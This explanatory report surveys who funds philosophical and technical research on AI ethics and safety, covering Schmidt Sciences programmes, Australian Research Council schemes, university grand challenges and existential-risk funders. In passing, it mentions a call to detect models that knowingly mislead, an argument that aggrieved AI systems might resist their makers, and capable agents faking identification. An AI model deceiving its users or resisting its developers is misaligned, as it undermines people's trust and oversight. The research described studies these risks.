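Philosophers are a small minority of fellows, and none of the seven senior fellows in 2025 was a philosopher. Their projects included an AI chemist, mathematical theories of how language models learn, and tools for proving that computer code is secure. Sheila McIlraith's project at Toronto was the closest to ethics. It aims to build systems that understand people's beliefs and desires and consider their "welfare and agency". Welfare and agency can conflict, for instance when a user tells her AI assistant to put all her savings into a friend's restaurant.

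The other 2026 projects described by ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, are also technical. Sahar Abdelnabi will study how to stop AI agents from trusting one another too much. Francis Bach will build a system for auditing whether an AI's actions are justified by the evidence and when the AI should defer. The system will compare the AI's behaviour with explicit safety constraints. Someone has to choose those constraints, and a philosopher could help, but AI2050 is funding the auditing system.

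### The Humanities and AI Virtual Institute

Schmidt Sciences funds teams of humanities scholars and AI researchers through its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute (HAVI). In HAVI's first round, Schmidt Sciences (2025) awarded $11 million to 23 teams, an average of about $480,000 each, after several rounds of review by its staff and outside experts. HAVI had made its first two awards earlier that year, to the Sorbonne to study Delacroix's paintings and to EduceLab, a facility that scans ancient objects.

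Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and Artificial Intelligence Virtual Institute (HAVI) RFP* opened the program's second round, with a deadline of 13 March 2026. It offered $100,000 to $299,999 for new projects of up to two years, and $300,000 to $800,000 for mature ones of up to three. Schmidt Sciences expected to make 15 to 25 awards. Applicants had to state one research question for the humanities and another for AI, in 1,000 characters each, and reviewers were to consider the likely effect on both fields. Teams could also ask for free computing time.

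HAVI caps overhead at 10 per cent of the whole award. On $400,000 of direct costs, the university could add about $44,000, compared with $60,000 under the John Templeton Foundation's rule. This is more generous than Schmidt Sciences' normal policy, which is to pay no overhead unless the award agreement allows it. Universities can recover some of the difference by itemising costs such as data storage.

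The call describes an exchange in which AI helps the humanities and the humanities help AI, but most of the funded projects use AI to help the humanities. The table covers the first round and 11 smaller awards listed in Schmidt Sciences' *2026 Humanities and AI Virtual Institute Development Awards* (2026). It sorts projects by their published descriptions. A project goes in the third column if its description makes testing or improving AI a goal in its own right.

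| Awards | Mainly use AI to study the humanities | Also aim to test or improve AI | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (23) | 19 | 4 | 0 |
| Development awards (11) | 5 | 5 | 1 |

One project, on whether AI could help people communicate with plants, is hard to classify. Another reader might classify two or three of the others differently, since many teams have to improve a model before they can use it.

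Typical first-round projects search satellite images for buried settlements, transcribe old shorthand and identify the printers of clandestine books. Four of the projects also aim to improve AI. In one, Matthew Wilkens's team at Cornell will build tests of whether a model can faithfully represent a particular culture or period. In another, Katherine Elkins's team at Kenyon College wants to prevent "cultural flattening", in which a model loses the differences between cultures, and will try its method on the history of jazz in New Orleans.

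Project descriptions depend partly on who writes them. Schmidt Sciences presents Abigail Jacobs's project at Michigan as a way for scholars to understand the history of science through its images. *Abigail Jacobs earns Schmidt Sciences grant for interdisciplinary research* (Hindi, 2025), written for Jacobs's university, says the project will also examine what AI systems overlook in those images. The project belongs in the third column according to Hindi's description.

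With a Schmidt Sciences grant, Peter Henderson's team at Princeton will trace how legal ideas start, spread and change across centuries of law. A court could use this work to learn where the idea of authorised access came from, but not to settle the normative question of whether an airline should be allowed to block a customer's AI agent. Princeton University's *Two professors receive grants from Schmidt Sciences to use AI* (2026) presents the awards as a way to accelerate humanities research, which seems accurate.

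"If Small Data Could Talk", one of the development awards, is the project closest to normative research. Its team will use James Baldwin's writings to investigate how language models represent, distort or erase moral and other values. To identify distortions, the team needs to interpret what Baldwin meant, which is a job for literary scholars, but whether a model should share his values is a separate question.

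In its second call, Schmidt Sciences explicitly ruled out "non-technical aspects of AI, including ethics, policy, and governance research", along with projects mainly about the history or critique of AI. It called these subjects important and left open the possibility of funding them later. An Oxford team funded in the first round is virtually unrolling ancient papyrus scrolls, partly to learn more about what Hellenistic philosophers thought about free will, but a philosopher who wanted to argue that chatbots undermine free will would be ineligible under the second call's rules.

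Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on the second round by summer 2026, but a full list of winners doesn't appear to be public yet. One winner is AXIS, a project Sarah Lang co-leads, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Sarah Lang’s AXIS Project Receives 2026 HAVI Funding*.

### The Science of Trustworthy AI

The Science of Trustworthy AI is Schmidt Sciences' main programme for technical safety research. Its 2026 call closed on 17 May, with decisions due in the summer. Schmidt Sciences offered one- to three-year awards in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and the other of $1 million to $5 million. The largest award would be half of the $10 million it announced for AI safety research in February 2025.

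Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the research agenda behind the call, compares the development of the most advanced AI to alchemy. Developers can make systems that work without a scientific understanding of what would make them trustworthy. The programme has three aims, which Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* lists for its researchers:

- to explain and forecast misalignment, including why models still learn goals that fail in unfamiliar situations after developers have trained them to be safe
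- to develop measurements and interventions that work across many systems
- to oversee AI with superhuman abilities and deal with the risks that arise when several AI systems interact

The call is for "technical research", so a purely normative proposal would almost certainly fail. But the agenda allows questions that aren't on its list if they clearly advance the same scientific goals, so some philosophers might still get funding. For example, researchers could test Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's observation that language models analyse moral problems well and then act inconsistently. They might ask a model whether an assistant should keep a promise to one customer when another offers more money, then give it a task in which it has made such a promise, and see whether it acts as it said an assistant should. A philosopher could help to choose cases where the right answer is clear, but she couldn't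 expect the programme to fund a year's work on resolving unclear ones.

The third aim leaves a similar gap. Researchers can get funding under it to study how people might supervise a system smarter than they are, but not to study who should appoint the supervisors.

Schmidt Sciences also ran a pilot call in 2026 on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Tel Aviv University's *Request for Proposals* lists funding of $300,000 to $1 million for ways of detecting deceptive behaviour and steering models towards the truth. The university's research office marked this call as suitable for the humanities and social sciences, but marked the Trustworthy AI call only for engineering and the exact sciences. Including the humanities may be justified, because the pilot covers models that "knowingly" give misleading advice, and it is hard to build a detector for that without some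 account of what it means for a language model to know something. Developing that account is philosophical AI research, though it comes before normative questions about what the model ought to do.

### Technology fortunes and AI ethics

People who made their money from technology and now pay for research on its ethics can influence that research by choosing the questions, even if they never interfere with the answers. Many people would object if a tobacco heir chose the questions for research on smoking, and the same objection applies here. The funders may have a financial interest in the results. Even if they don't, they have spent their careers among people who believe the technology is good for the world, so they are likely to find some questions more sensible than others.

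The objection is strongest against AI2050. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, leads the programme with a current Google executive, who compiled its list of problems. Schmidt also lists among his activities the venture capital firm Innovation Endeavors and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technologies such as AI. A researcher who answered problem 8 by arguing that the United States should slow down unilaterally would be arguing against a cause that her funder supports elsewhere.

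AI2050's founding question also assumes that AI has turned out well. Problem 1 presents artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, as something that could bring great benefits, and problem 8 mentions governing its emergence, but the list doesn't include whether anyone should build it. A philosopher who thinks 2050 would be best with much less AI could try to make a case for funding, perhaps under problem 10, but her work would fit the program awkwardly. Announcing the 2025 fellows, Schmidt said that AI was "underhyped", especially in its potential to benefit humanity.

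The best answer from Schmidt's side came at AI2050's launch, when Schmidt Futures said the fellowships were for ambitious work that is "typically hard to fund but critical to get right". If nobody else would pay for this work, turning the money down means it doesn't get done. That is a strong reason for a philosopher to accept a fellowship, but a weaker reason to let the Schmidts and Manyika choose the problems, since the same money could fund problems that other people chose.

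The list provides some defence because it includes topics Google has reason to be uncomfortable with: competition, network effects (the tendency of a service to become more valuable as more people use it), and races in which developers neglect safety. The MINT Lab grant is also mildly reassuring, because the lab's director argues that companies running search engines govern their users and need proper authority to do so. But it is one small grant, and a funder can support a few critics without changing how it spends most of its money. Findings from research on corporate funding in AI departments may not apply here, because the Schmidts are giving away their own money.

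The objection applies less to HAVI and the Trustworthy AI programme because they fund so little ethics. Their money could still affect the subject by drawing philosophers towards work on tests and tools. Young philosophers may well learn to code if the only funding available to them is a share of a $1 million technical grant.

Schmidt Sciences could answer much of the objection to AI2050, at almost no cost, by asking people with no stake in Google to write the next version of its list. It could let them add the question of whether to build artificial general intelligence at all. Manyika says he expects to keep revising the list, and the current version is more than three years old.

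## Research councils and university grand-challenge schemes

Research councils distribute government research money, mostly on the advice of academics. A philosopher who applies to one can usually choose her own question, without having to fit a private donor's wishes or list of problems. But she has to convince a committee of academics, most of whom don't work on AI, and in some countries a politician can overrule them. Universities also fund research with their own money through grand-challenge schemes.

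### The Future Fellowship

The Australian Research Council funds every subject except medicine and has a grants budget of just over A$1 billion a year. Its Future Fellowships let mid-career academics, usually five to fifteen years past their doctorates, spend four years on a project of their choice.

Prior and Brennan, in *Australian Research Council Amendment (Review Response) Bill 2023*, a briefing for the Australian parliament, explain how the Australian Research Council picks projects. At least two specialists write detailed reports on an application, and the applicant replies in writing. At least two academics with broader expertise then assess the application using the reports and the reply. A selection committee discusses the resulting ranking and recommends whom to fund and how much to give them. The broader assessors and the committee members come from the council's College of Experts,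 which then had 318 members.

The written reply is especially useful for research on AI because it lets the applicant answer specialists from different fields before the committee decides. For example, a computer scientist might find a question about machine agency too vague to answer, while a philosopher might think the question belongs in computer science.

According to the Australian Research Council's *Selection Report*, the council approved 100 of 664 applications for fellowships starting in 2025, a success rate of 15.1 per cent. The applicant's record and abilities counted for 50 per cent of the marks, the project's quality and originality for 25 per cent, its benefits for 15 per cent, and its feasibility and fit with the university's plans for 10 per cent. Someone with ten years of excellent papers on the ethics of punishment could therefore propose a project on AI and start with a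 large advantage over a researcher who has spent her short career on AI, in a field with few established journals. The newer researcher might score lower overall even with a better project.

The council divides applications among four panels. Philosophers apply to the panel for the humanities, creative arts, and social, behavioural and economic sciences, where they compete with historians, psychologists and economists. Computer scientists apply to the engineering and computing panel. Applicants whose project needs both disciplines have to pick one panel and write for readers who may know only one of the disciplines.

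The humanities and social sciences panel had the lowest success rate in 2025, at 14.2 per cent, compared with 14.3 per cent for engineering and computing and 17.1 per cent for mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth sciences. These differences are small. Two or three more fellowships would have raised the humanities panel's rate to the overall rate.

Fellows get between A$184,174 and A$261,721 a year towards their salary and associated costs, plus up to A$60,000 a year for the project. This is generous for a philosopher who mainly needs time to think. The grant won't pay for a research engineer, so a fellow who wants to run evaluations of AI systems has to find other funding or learn to run them herself.

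The fellowship can also lead to a permanent job. The council wants universities to keep its fellows in continuing posts, and it asks each university whether it could move the candidate into one when the funding ends. The university's answer doesn't guarantee a post, but foundations seldom ask this question when they award three-year grants.

Applicants also have to write a statement for the council's national interest test. This is easy for a project on how welfare offices should use AI and harder for one on the moral status of AI systems, though an applicant studying moral status could reasonably say that Australia will eventually need laws on the subject.

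### Finding a partner who will pay

The Australian Research Council's *Linkage Projects* scheme supports research with organisations outside universities, such as businesses, charities and government agencies. It offers A$50,000 to A$300,000 a year for two to five years. The main condition is that the partners' contributions, in cash and in kind, must at least match the amount requested from the council. Macquarie University tells its researchers that the partners' cash contributions must normally be at least 25 per cent of the request.

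A philosopher who wants A$400,000 over four years to study when a business may block a customer's AI agent would need partners to contribute at least as much, including A$100,000 in cash unless they qualify for an exemption. A consumer group that wants the answer may not have the cash, while an airline that could pay might prefer a study of how to detect agents. If the airline joins anyway, it can negotiate the research question before the application is submitted.

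Some questions have no obvious funding partner. For example, few organisations would pay A$100,000 to find out whether an AI system could be a person, and the most likely ones are those that build AI systems.

### The minister's veto

Until 2024 the council could only recommend grants, which the education minister then approved or rejected. Prior and Brennan cite an official review that found at least four ministers had intervened on at least six occasions between 2005 and 2021. According to reports at the time, the usual reason was poor value for money, which the assessors had already considered. In 2020 the minister referred 18 recommended projects to the security agencies and eventually rejected 5 on national security grounds.

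Times Higher Education's *Australian Research Council reforms pass parliament* (2024) puts the total at 32 vetoed grants, mostly in the humanities. The council funded more than 29,000 projects between 2004 and 2024, so ministers vetoed about one for every 900 that went ahead. The veto may have had a larger effect by discouraging researchers from proposing topics that newspapers could ridicule, but there is no way to count the applications they didn't write. The veto also annoyed the assessors. Two members of the College of Experts resigned in 2022, and one, Andrew Francis, complained of seeing "somebody who doesn't know about the area make a snap judgement".

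Many academics wanted Australia to adopt the Haldane Principle, under which governments set the rules and researchers choose the projects. Parliament largely adopted this principle in March 2024. Since July 2024, a new board has approved most Australian Research Council grants. Its deputy chair, the philosopher Susan Dodds, also sat on the panel that reviewed the council, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Review of the Australian Research Council Act 2001*. The 2025 Future Fellowships were among the first awards the board approved, according to the council's *$114.6 million awarded to support Australia’s outstanding research talent*.

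The minister still approves grants in "designated" programmes, which are mostly large research centres, and can block any project for reasons of security, defence or international relations. Under the Bill as introduced, the minister would consider foreign government funding, links with overseas universities and anything else that seemed appropriate. Prior and Brennan think this arguably leaves the minister wide discretion. A philosopher who wanted to work with colleagues in Beijing on how China and Australia should govern military AI would have some reason to worry about a refusal, although the minister would have to report it to parliament.

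### Seven new schemes

The Australian Research Council is now replacing most of this system. Its *National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* (July 2026) reduces fifteen schemes to seven and ends salary funding for mid-career and senior fellows, which will end the Future Fellowship. The council will also reconsider the national interest test.

The 2026 round of Future Fellowships is the largest so far. The Australian Research Council's *$344 million investment backs ambitious research across Australia* announces more than A$344 million for over 290 projects, nearly three times as many as in 2025.

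The table compares the two existing schemes with the planned schemes that a philosopher of AI might use. The amounts for the planned schemes are provisional.

| Scheme | Who can apply | What it pays | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fellowship (ending) | Mid-career researchers | Salary contribution and up to A$60,000 a year, for four years | Board |
| Linkage Projects (ending) | Teams with an outside partner | A$50,000 to A$300,000 a year for two to five years, which partners must match | Board |
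| Initiate | Researchers up to five years past a doctorate | Salary and A$50,000 a year for up to three years | Board |
| Explore | Anyone, for riskier ideas | A$50,000 to A$400,000 a year for up to three years | Board |
| Breakthrough | Anyone | A$200,000 to A$600,000 a year for up to five years | Board |
| Collaborate | Teams from several institutions, with a partner | A$1 million to A$2 million a year for up to five years | Minister |
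| Prioritise | Teams from several institutions, with a partner, on national priorities | A$4 million to A$6 million a year for up to seven years | Minister |

The change will leave a mid-career philosopher who wants four years to write a book worse off, but it may help one who wants to run a small lab, since the larger Breakthrough grants could pay for two postdoctoral researchers and an engineer. The council is making the change because it believes senior researchers get too much of the money. They made up about 45 per cent of the investigators it funded in 2023, while researchers within five years of their doctorates made up 15 per cent. The council estimates the new schemes could support up to 200 more projects a year.

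The redesign also leaves the minister with a substantial role. Collaborate and Prioritise will run in alternate years, with Collaborate receiving about 19 per cent of the money in its years and Prioritise 7 per cent. An AI ethics project large enough to involve several universities and a government department would probably need the minister's approval.

Explore may be the best of the new schemes for unusual questions. It is partly a response to academics who told the council that its assessment might be too conservative for risky research. Its success will depend partly on the assessors, and the council plans to change how it recruits and trains them and to use more assessors from other countries. The Australian Research Council's *Release of the National Competitive Grants Program Policy Review Final Report* gives March 2027 as the expected opening date, a month after the last round of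 the old Discovery Projects scheme.

### Directed programmes in Britain and the Netherlands

British philosophers who choose their own questions are less likely to win funding. The *Update on applicant led funding schemes* from UKRI, the umbrella body for the country's research councils, gives average success rates of 6.9 per cent for Curiosity and 5.1 per cent for Catalyst, two open schemes in the arts and humanities. If an application takes a month to write, applicants together spend about twenty months writing for every Catalyst grant awarded.

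The Arts and Humanities Research Council, part of UKRI, has also funded a directed programme on AI called Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), with about £16 million over six years. The University of Edinburgh leads it, with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI. Its theme is what the arts and humanities can contribute to the responsible use of AI, and it has placed researchers with companies and public bodies to work on this.

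The Dutch government gave about €18 million to Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a ten-year programme led by the University of Twente that began in 2020. Its researchers study how new technologies unsettle the concepts people use to judge them. One example is whether robots that look after elderly people well but feel nothing for them are providing care. Someone could defend the old concept of care or argue that people should change it.

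BRAID has more money per year. It would suit a philosopher who wants to help a broadcaster decide how to use AI in its newsroom, while the Dutch programme would suit one who wants to know whether an AI system could be an author. The Dutch programme lasts ten years, which gives doctoral students time to train and revise their views but leaves philosophers outside the consortium with a long wait for the next programme.

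### Public money in 2025 and 2026

American grants proved less secure than their recipients had assumed. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities, which had funded NC State's AI ethics centre the year before, cancelled more than 1,400 grants in many fields. In July a federal judge in New York issued a preliminary ruling that the cancellations had probably violated some grantees' right to free speech. Even grantees who win in court may lose researchers to other jobs in the meantime.

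The National Science Foundation supports some work on AI ethics through its programme on ethical and responsible research. The Center for Practical Ethics' *Mapping AI Ethics Education Through Intervention Types, Faculty Perceptions, and Institutional Contexts* describes a $400,000 grant to researchers at Virginia Tech, Mississippi and Texas A&M, two of them philosophers. They will survey how American universities teach AI ethics and interview the people who teach it. The results may help universities teach the subject better, but they can't settle the ethical questions that the courses cover. A national survey is easier to justify to a science funder like the National Science Foundation than an argument about what AI companies owe their users.

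Canada's federal government has started to fund sociotechnical AI safety research through the Canadian AI Safety Institute. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) announced eight projects in March, funded through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The average award is a little over $125,000, which would cover less than four months of the first section's illustrative budget for a small group.

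Four of the eight projects are about how AI affects what people believe or whom they trust:

- Jean-François Godbout's team will test how well AI can correct factual misconceptions among English and French speakers in Canada, and consider the ethics of tailoring the corrections to each person.
- Semra Sevi and Can Mekik will compare the effects of one political conversation with a chatbot and of several over time.
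- Michael Inzlicht will study whether chatbots that express empathy lead people to trust them too much in medical settings.
- Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson will test whether a second AI system can catch biased information before it influences a public consultation.

The others cover Indigenous governance of AI, how to certify AI for particular professional roles, how to make language models understand social institutions, and how to let communities steer a model's behaviour.

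These projects are mostly empirical, but several depend on a normative judgment. Inzlicht wants to find out which features of a chatbot produce inappropriate trust, so he needs a standard for when trust is appropriate. He can identify some cases of inappropriate trust by checking whether people make worse medical decisions. But he can't use that test to judge the trust of a lonely patient who makes the same decisions as before but now prefers the chatbot to his doctor.

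The project on steering models, which Clemens Possnig leads with two colleagues, comes closest to political philosophy. The team will try methods such as quadratic voting, which lets people show how strongly they feel. Each person gets a budget of credits, and the number of credits used on an issue is the square of the number of votes cast on it. With nine credits, someone could cast one vote on each of nine issues or three votes on a single issue. If a small religious group cares intensely that a model never jokes about its prophet, and most users mildly prefer that it does, quadratic voting may let the group win. Economic theory can show how people would vote and how they might cheat, but the team also has to decide whether strong feelings should count for more.

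Davidson names computer science, sociology, economics and Indigenous governance as the fields involved. Philosophy isn't on the list, although CIFAR says the projects look at AI safety through the humanities as well as the social sciences.

### How a grand-challenge scheme works

Universities set up grand-challenge schemes partly because research councils judge work by discipline. The University of Texas at Austin began its scheme, Bridging Barriers, in 2016 by asking its researchers for ideas. It sorted the ideas into themes and formed working groups, which met many times (UT Austin, 2021). Teams submitted research plans, and the university launched three challenges, on climate, health and AI. Each gets $10 million of internal money over eight to ten years, with staff to help raise more.

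A challenge then distributes much of its money as seed grants, small awards to teams from several departments. The university expects these teams to use their early results to win larger external grants. When the challenge ends, usually after three to ten years, work that has attracted outside income or a permanent place in a department can continue.

The University of Maryland committed $30 million to 50 projects in the first round of its grand-challenge scheme in 2023, and says that they brought in another $55 million. Some of those researchers would have won outside grants anyway, so the true return is lower, possibly much lower.

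Universities can also end these schemes early. Washburn (2025), in *Grand Challenges initiative concludes*, reported that the University of Nebraska–Lincoln had cancelled the last year of its competition because it was unsure of its budget. The university said it would keep funding multi-year projects it had already approved, provided they made progress.

### Good Systems

Good Systems, the AI grand challenge at the University of Texas at Austin, started in September 2019, three years after the university first asked for ideas. The student newspaper, The Daily Texan, reported that the program would study how to use AI ethically for society's benefit. Kenneth Fleischmann, a professor of information, chaired its executive team.

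UT Austin chose its first four projects, including one on AI suited to children aged ten to fourteen, for their feasibility, significance, mix of disciplines and use of seed money. Its *RFP* for the second year divided the work into defining good systems, evaluating them and building them. Philosophers fit naturally into the work of defining good systems. A team building a scheduling system for nurses, for example, needs to know whether a good schedule shares night shifts equally or gives them to the nurses who mind them least.

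By 2021 Good Systems had more than 130 researchers from 30 departments, and its partners included the City of Austin, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Sony. Its $10 million in funding, spread over eight years, comes to $1.25 million a year, or less than $10,000 a year per researcher. This pays for meetings, students and small studies, but it can't cover time off from teaching for many philosophers.

The programme was still making grants in its seventh year. UT Austin's *iSchool Professors Smith, Huff, and Ding Awarded Good Systems Seed Grants* (2026) announced six one-year awards of up to $50,000 each, including one for work on gaps in maternity care. UT Austin's *Good Systems Awards Seed Grants to Six Faculty Teams Advancing Human-Centered AI* adds that the teams are to look for outside money to continue their work. The university planned for its grand challenges to finish in about 2027, which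 gives the teams reason to look soon.

### Humanising Machine Intelligence

The Australian National University (ANU) gave philosophers a larger role. Its Humanising Machine Intelligence project began as one of four entries in a contest. The teams presented their ideas at a pitch night in September 2018, and the university would fund only one, according to *Humanising Machine Intelligence* (2018), a post on the blog Higher Education Whisperer.

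Humanising Machine Intelligence was a runner-up in ANU's grand-challenge scheme. According to ANU's *Strategic Research Initiatives Governance Framework* (2023), winning teams got A$10 million, while the two runners-up that year got smaller sums to develop their projects, which their colleges matched. ANU promised Humanising Machine Intelligence more than A$1.5 million a year for at least three years, or at least A$4.5 million in total. That is more than most of the philosophy grants described in earlier sections.

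Lazar, who has also held grants from the Australian Research Council, led the project, which brought together philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists to design AI that reflected "Australian values". That phrase may have helped a national university justify funding moral philosophy. Lazar said at the launch that he wasn't assuming Australians shared a single set of values, and that they should settle their disagreements about AI democratically, as they do others. The keynote speaker was the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who later co-directed BRAID.

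By April 2023 the project's director was Lexing Xie, a computer scientist. Her research includes work on how online items drive attention to each other and a tool for documenting the choices people make when they prepare data (UT Austin, 2023). The project's priorities seem to have shifted too. ANU's *Computing for Social Good Seed Research Grant* (2023) offered A$5,000 to A$25,000 for work lasting up to a year, from a total of A$200,000. Teams had to include at least one member of the School of Computing but did not have to include a philosopher.

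Applicants wrote two pages, met possible collaborators at a "research speed dating" session, pitched their idea over lunch and revised it five days later. They heard the result in about a month, much faster than they would from a research council. The grants covered research assistants in the School of Computing, but not investigators' salaries or relief from teaching, which are what a philosopher mostly needs. The organisers hoped the scheme would bring in outside research income within three to five years.

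ANU stopped adding challenges after 2019 because COVID had hurt its finances. It celebrated the five existing ones at a closing event in November 2023. Anne Bruestle, who led the health challenge, told ANU that it had raised a new generation of researchers who found it natural to work across disciplines. The university's own framework was more critical of its large research initiatives. Several had started without agreement on what success would mean, and some had spent too little on explaining their results. Humanising Machine Intelligence wasn't among the three initiatives the framework named as having brought in more outside money, but those three were only examples.

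The project's most lasting result may have been the researchers it supported. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who had held a research post on the project, went on to lead research at Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures and then joined the faculty at Carnegie Mellon University. She had also worked at DeepMind, so her later career can't be credited to ANU alone. But a few years' salary at the right moment can keep someone in a field with hardly any permanent jobs. This benefit is hard to see in a university's accounts because it goes to the researcher's next employer.

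### Freedom, delay and other people's budgets

Research councils are probably the best source of money for a philosopher whose conclusions other funders would dislike. For example, a philosopher arguing for public ownership of AI companies would struggle to satisfy Templeton's donor intent. At the Australian Research Council, she would need good referee reports and a plausible benefit to Australia, and since 2024 the minister has had much less power to block her grant.

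In the second Linkage round of 2025, applicants had until 1 October to respond to their assessors, and the Australian Research Council expected to announce the results between mid-February and early March. A wait of about five months can matter a lot to researchers testing a current AI model, though it matters little to those developing a theory of legitimate authority.

Disciplinary panels are harder to defend because they make it difficult to fund a philosopher and an engineer together, although they usefully spare philosophers from having to convince engineers that philosophy is worth funding. One reason ANU gave for its own initiatives was that Australia's funding system did too little for research across disciplines. The initiatives worked while the university had money, but by August 2025 it was running a savings programme. That month it told the national regulator that it was about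 to end forced redundancies under the programme and invite a second round of voluntary departures (ANU, 2025).

A permanent post is therefore still the best support a philosopher can get from public money, since it lets her work on unfashionable questions for decades. But its security depends on the university's finances. The Australian Research Council expects that universities will have to change their workforce plans once it stops paying mid-career and senior salaries. A university short of money may respond by hiring fewer philosophers or favouring those who can bring in grants from elsewhere.

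## How existential-risk funders choose what to support

Existential-risk funders ask how much a project would lower the chance of a catastrophe and whether the same money would lower it more somewhere else, while research councils ask whether the project is good research. Two of the largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives mostly through Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, who gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

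### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Many of these funders come out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Effective altruists usually rank causes by three factors:

- Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem.
- Tractability is how much of the problem people would solve if they increased the resources going into it by a given percentage.
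- Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar makes, so it is high when few people are working on the problem.

Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra dollar, because the middle terms cancel:

(good ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that completely solving an AI safety problem would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The world spends $50 million a year on it, and doubling that would solve a tenth of the problem. A grant of $500,000 raises spending by 1 per cent, which solves about a thousandth of the problem and lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 100,000. If the world were already spending $500 million, the same grant would do a tenth as much.

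With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk by 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives on average, at about $6 each. Even if the guess of one percentage point is a thousand times too high, the cost is about $6,000 a life, still cheap. This is why safety funders are willing to fund projects that will probably fail. Critics distrust the method because nobody can observe a drop of 1 in 100,000, so the funder never finds out whether the estimate was accurate.

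Funders apply the same reasoning to individual grants. A lab's first $200,000 might hire a researcher it badly needs, while its tenth $200,000 might pay for a nicer office. A funder should therefore stop giving to the lab when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, even if the lab is still the best organisation the funder is considering.

### What a philosophy proposal has to show

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals: AI Governance*, which closed in January 2026, describes how staff assessed applications. They looked for a "theory of change", or a plausible account of how the work would make a global catastrophe less likely or less severe. They also considered the applicant's record, judgment and awareness of the project's risks, as well as its cost. For research projects, the call suggests asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for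 strategy or policy.

Safety funders want to know who will act on an argument and what those people will do, whereas the Australian Research Council can reward an original argument even if nobody outside philosophy is likely to act on it.

A safety funder would almost certainly reject a proposal that asked only whether an airline may block a customer's AI agent, because that question is mostly about fairness between customers and companies. But Pattison and colleagues also want agents to identify themselves and whoever authorised them, and a proposal could start there. If websites demand reliable identification, investigators can trace an agent that causes harm, and its owner can shut it down before it does more. However, websites might not demand it, investigators might be slow, and an agent capable of causing a catastrophe might also be capable of faking its identification. If the applicant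 gives each of the three steps a one in three chance of success, the plan has about a 1 in 27 chance of working. Those odds could be good enough for a safety funder if the catastrophe is large and the grant is small.

Research on the moral status of AI systems is harder to fit to these funders' priorities. An applicant could take up Anil Seth's worry about seeing consciousness where there is none, or argue that systems with real grievances would have a reason to resist their makers. Both arguments justify the research by its bearing on risk. A philosopher who thinks mistreating an artificial person would be wrong in itself has to put her main reason second, unless the funder also cares about the welfare of AI systems for its own sake.

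Howells-Whitaker and Lazar observe that language models analyse moral problems well but act inconsistently. This observation needs much less adapting for these funders, because if a powerful system can identify the right action but takes a different one, little else has to go wrong for a catastrophe to follow.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, on its grants. In its governance call, it also offered to pass strong applications to more than twenty other philanthropists. Habryka (2026) writes in *Lightcone Commons* that Coefficient Giving has arranged over a billion dollars of grants for Moskovitz. That total covers many subjects besides AI.

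Its AI grants now come from a fund called Navigating Transformative AI, where "transformative" means likely to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2025 it ran a call for technical safety research worth about $40 million, covering 21 areas. Most were for people who run experiments on AI models, but one, on conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI, could have suited a philosopher.

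Coefficient Giving's funding call for AI governance covered six areas: technical tools for governing AI, government policy, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis of the risks. The funder excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". It welcomed applicants who disagreed with its staff, but warned that people familiar with the thinking behind its grants would probably do better.

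Coefficient Giving's application process was quicker than that of the John Templeton Foundation, which takes almost a year to decide. Applicants spent up to an hour on a short expression of interest and could expect an answer within three weeks. Those who got through spent two to six hours on a full proposal, and Coefficient Giving aimed to tell them within another three weeks whether it would investigate the grant.

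Coefficient Giving's first grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, a range that would easily cover the small group budgeted in the first section. It preferred other funders to handle requests below $200,000 a year, such as a philosopher's request for $60,000 to finish a book. It also set a higher standard for general support than for project grants, and expected organisations that asked for general support to continue the kind of work they had already done well. A lab with a good record in law that wanted to move into ethics would therefore have done better to apply for a project grant.

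Coefficient Giving closed the call on 25 January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves. Staff decide what project or organisation is missing, look for someone to found it, and persuade that person to take the money. The gaps they have identified include work on better model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave. Philosophers could do that work well, but without an open call they can get funding only if staff already know them or find them. Coefficient Giving expected to give more for AI governance in 2026 than before and said it would probably open new calls, but it hadn't decided when.

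### The S-Process

Jaan Tallinn recruits a panel of advisers with differing views for each funding round and lets them compete for his trust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises the rounds. Through the fund, he has helped to direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026).

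The table shows the total of each year's rounds. Figures for 2019 to 2024 come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and those for the latest year come from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The more recent figures are amounts the fund expected to distribute.

| Year | Total |
|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
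| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.1 million |
| 2023 | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $34.9 million |

The "S" stands for simulation. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good every additional dollar would do. The curve usually falls as the applicant gets more money.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
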